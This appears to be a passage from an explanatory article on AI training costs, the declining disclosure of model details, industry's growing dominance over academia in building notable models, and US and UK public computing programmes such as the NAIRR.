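The final training run is only part of a model's cost. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the researchers also counted experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay. They estimated that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. Even so, giving universities free computing would not remove the whole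 difference in resources between them and companies.

### The latest estimates and the decline in disclosure

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI added estimates of $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2. The table compares its estimates for selected models across editions, in millions of dollars.

| Model | Year | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | On owned hardware |
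|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.80 | 4.3 | 4 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 11.35 | 6.4 | 6 | – |
| PaLM | 2022 | 8.01 | 12.4 | 12 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | – | 78 | 79 | 40 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | – | 191 | 192 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | – | – | 170 | – |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | – | – | 107 | – |

(The last column comes from Cottier and colleagues. A dash means that the table has no estimate.)

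Neither of the 2024 models cost as much as Gemini Ultra, but costs may still have been rising. According to HAI, Epoch AI could estimate the cost of only a few models from that year, including Llama 3.1-405B. In July 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. Cottier and colleagues had expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost that much by the start of 2027.

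The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much lower cost, about $6 million, for its December 2024 model, V3. Critics objected that this left out salaries, research and the purchase of hardware. HAI's estimates also leave out salaries and research, so DeepSeek's figure is closer in scope to HAI's $170 million estimate for Llama 3.1-405B than to the full cost of developing a model.

The 2026 chapter has no section on training cost. Stanford HAI reports in it that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in its original count for 2025 without training code.

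Companies were already less open than universities before this. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that all-academic teams published their code 81% of the time. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower, though the sample is small.

Epoch AI needs the training time to calculate chip-hours directly, and the parameter count and amount of data to count operations. When developers don't publish these numbers, it may find some of them in other public information, but otherwise it has to rely on benchmark results. HAI writes that compute "can be estimated even when not directly reported" and that it has continued to rise. HAI is more cautious about comparing American and Chinese models, because American developers have not reported their compute in recent years.

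In the same chapter, HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. HAI attributes this to careful selection of the training data. Inferring compute from those benchmarks alone would wrongly suggest that the two models needed similar amounts.

Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the companies with some of the largest models have stopped reporting. Charts of model size by sector therefore probably understate industry's lead.

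## Use of the figures in the debate over who controls AI development

### What the Index's directors and the press made of the count

Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault, the co-directors of the 2023 AI Index, drew a political conclusion from their data. In the introduction to Stanford HAI's report, they wrote that their analysis showed AI to be "increasingly defined by the actions of a small set of private sector actors". The sector count supports only part of this. It shows that companies built most of the models Epoch AI had selected, but 32 models could come from three companies or from 32. (Clark worked at Anthropic, so he belonged to the group he was describing.)

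In an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2023), Perrault raised the narrower question of to what extent universities would get the resources to build their own large models, "rather than tinker with models from the ...". That question would matter just as much if the ratio of industry to academic models were 32 to ten.

IEEE Spectrum also reported the 32-to-three comparison but left out the word "significant", so the figures read like totals. The actual totals must be much higher, because researchers train models for thousands of papers a year. The magazine also credited HAI with collecting the data, which Epoch AI had done. Without the qualifier and the name of the database, readers may not realize that the list was hand-picked.

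Writers still use the finding, with newer numbers. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) cited industry's share of more than 90% from the 2026 edition and specified that it covered the notable models the Index tracked. He argued that public agencies should fund projects in which universities and hospitals pool computing power and learn from each other's data while keeping control of it, but he didn't ask for universities to match companies' largest models. In his view, universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the place where it was developed. His proposal depends little on the exact figure and would make about as much sense if industry's share were 60%.

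### Related research on industry's lead

A year before the 2023 edition, Clark had helped make a similar case in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper he co-wrote. It reports that the compute used in large AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, while academia's share of the most compute-intensive results had fallen sharply. About ten years earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet on a desktop machine with two graphics chips for a few thousand dollars.

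The paper also explains why companies were willing to spend so much. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's overall performance and its size, training data and compute. Companies could use them to estimate a larger model's cost and roughly how much better it would be, which made large investments less risky. Universities had scientific reasons to build such models, but usually lacked the money and engineers.

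According to Ganguli and colleagues, the largest language models that anyone could download for free had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, one to two orders of magnitude fewer than companies' largest models. That range became outdated later in 2022, when BigScience, the collaboration behind one of those free models, released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a broader study in the journal *Science* in 2023, shortly before that year's Index. They argued that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, as MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises it. A follow-up article, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, gives these figures:

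| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies' image-recognition models were also 29 times as large as academic ones on average in 2021.

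The conference and benchmark rows count joint work as industry's, while the Index does not. Even so, 62% of the conference papers in 2020 had no industry author. The row on the largest models covers only the ten biggest at a time. Its data came from researchers who later founded Epoch AI, so it adds little independent support to the Index's count. The figures on hiring and conferences come from other sources and are better evidence that the shift extends beyond one database.

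### From resources to control

Critics of industry's lead broadly argue that leading models need resources that only companies have, so companies decide which problems researchers work on. Outsiders then lose the ability to check companies' systems or to build alternatives that serve the public. The count of models is relevant mainly to the claim about resources, and the other claims need other evidence.

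Public spending on AI is small compared with companies' spending. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, according to Brookings, and the European Union $1.2 billion. Google spent about $1.5 billion in 2019 on its DeepMind laboratory alone. In Canada, academic demand for graphics chips on the national research platform rose 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

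Governments could afford to build a leading model. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that large physics projects cost far more than training a leading model did in 2022. The Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, was expected to cost about $1 billion. The comparison makes a leading model look slightly more affordable than it is, since a collider can run for decades and a model may be out of date within a year or two. The largest training runs have also become much more expensive since 2022. Still, universities lack resources partly because of what governments choose to fund.

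It is harder to show that companies set the direction of research. Brookings argues that AI lacks the division of labour found in many fields, where universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. Its example is the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which Google researchers invented in 2017 as basic research and companies put into their models almost at once. Benchmark results also influence what other researchers work on next, and companies hold most of the records. Earlier research cited in the Brookings article found that company researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and pay less attention to ethics and to uses such as health care.

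However, universities still write most AI papers and contribute to most of the highly cited ones, and Liang and colleagues found academic papers more novel than industry's. This suggests that companies aren't alone in choosing the field's research questions. But paper counts can't establish who sets the direction of research, since many academics may study a topic because a company's model made it important. The Transformer is also an awkward example of corporate control, since Google published the design and anyone could build on it. Companies seem to have a great deal of influence over the direction of research, but the evidence doesn't show that they control it. Their influence may grow if they keep disclosing less about their models.

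As an example of outside scrutiny, Brookings cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. The article warns that academics will struggle to do such work if they can neither access companies' systems nor build competing ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products and did not have to build a rival system, so their example supports better access much more than it supports a larger academic share of notable models.

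Many developers provide some of that access by releasing their models' weights, the learned parameters. Researchers can run these models on their own machines, modify them and examine how they work. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI counted 98 of the 149 foundation models of 2023 as open, or 66%, up from 33% in 2021. The notable models of 2025 were less open. Developers offered 45 of the 95 in Stanford HAI's original count through an API, an online interface they control, and models with unrestricted weights were the second-largest group. Weights alone don't show what data a developer used for training, and only four of the 95 models came with open-source training code.

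Universities can study many questions using smaller models, but some abilities appear only in large ones. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A researcher with access only to the smallest versions could not have observed this ability, and could miss a harmful one in the same way.

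Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. A university can therefore soon afford to run experiments at a level of performance that was recently very expensive. Falling prices are much less help to researchers who want to train a leading model or examine the newest one soon after its release.

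### A sector, a few firms or a few countries

Writers often conflate concentration in one sector, in a few firms and in a few countries. The 2023 count shows concentration in a sector, while the 2026 edition also counts models by organisation. In Stanford HAI's original count for 2025, OpenAI had 19 of the 95 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together made up 44%. With Anthropic's seven and xAI's five, the top five companies had 57%.

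The field is concentrated, though no company is close to a majority and the chart lists 20 organisations. Positions can change quickly. Meta has the second-highest total since 2014, with 86 models, but it had only three in 2025. A high count can also simply reflect frequent releases.

HAI also writes in the 2026 edition that frontier systems are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". A tally for one year can't show an increase, and the older figures aren't comparable because they come from Ecosystem Graphs, which has different rules for inclusion. Using that source in the 2024 edition, HAI counted 18 foundation models from Google, 11 from Meta and nine from Microsoft for 2023, together 26% of the total. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of company research, described a "diverse ecosystem of companies", with Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the most important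 measures.

The supply of hardware is more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Even the companies with the most notable models depend on these suppliers.

The tally by organisation lists four models for Tsinghua University and three for the University of Illinois in 2025, but only one model that year came from academia alone. Most of these university models must therefore have been joint projects, probably mostly with companies.

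The figures changed more by country than by sector. The United States and China had 19 of the 38 models (50%) in HAI's first count for 2022 and, allowing for double counting, at most 80 of the 95 (84%) in its first count for 2025. Industry's share rose from 84% to 92% over the same period. But the two countries already had up to 85% in the count for 2023, when Epoch AI's list was more than twice as long as the year before, so some of their increase may come from the small and early count for 2022.

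A policy can reduce one kind of concentration and leave another unchanged or make it worse. When HAI added three South Korean models to its figures for 2025, South Korea's share rose, but all three models came from companies. More computing power for American universities might lower industry's share of notable models but raise America's.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data, models and training. Stanford HAI linked it to the cost estimates in the 2024 edition, writing that rising costs had "effectively excluded universities" from developing leading foundation models and that President Biden's executive order on AI sought to level the field by creating the NAIRR. Universities still released 28 foundation models in 2023, so the exclusion can apply only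 to the most advanced ones.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, started a pilot in January 2024 with companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the agency is now making the programme permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF reported that by September 2026 the programme had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners.

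That month NSF announced an operations center for the programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The award pays for coordination, an online portal, user support and training. Federal agencies, universities and companies supply the computing. In August, NSF had also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs.

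Congress has been slower to give the NAIRR a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported. It approved a new version 29 to 0 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Clark and Perrault raised much the same concern, but Obernolte did not mention the Index in the remarks Roll Call quoted.

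The House Science Committee's page for the bill, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists committee approval as the latest step. It also names the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, among the bill's supporters. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced their own version of the bill in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year and to offer some free access. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofit institutions could use it, as could federal agencies and some small businesses with federal funding. The bill does not specify an amount of funding for the NAIRR.

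### Whether the resources match the gap

The announced sums are far too small for universities to compete with companies in building leading models. The operations center and the regional hubs will receive a total of $135 million over several years, less than the $170 million that HAI estimates for the computing behind one model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. This comparison understates the size of the programme because it leaves out the computing that companies and agencies contribute. An earlier federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which Brookings called modest beside industry's spending. By HAI's estimate, that would pay for about two and a half training runs like Llama's each year, with nothing left for hundreds of other projects.

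The NAIRR is better suited to studying models than to competing with the companies that build them. Bruch says its goals include research on interpretability (how models work inside), security and trust. It could achieve these goals and still leave the Index's ratio almost unchanged. One weakness is that it relies partly on companies for its resources, although it is meant to make researchers less dependent on them. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the choice between public and private infrastructure can centralise power in different ways. They also cautioned that giving more groups substantial computing power could increase some safety risks.

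Britain is spending more on supercomputers. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, as Salmon (2026) described in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. In 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion to expand it twentyfold by 2030. Academics will have to share it with companies and the public sector.

Public computing can produce a large model. BLOOM, trained on a French supercomputer, was about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. But Google's PaLM, from the same year as BLOOM, was three times as large. South Korea's government has instead supported companies' foundation models, which count toward industry's total.
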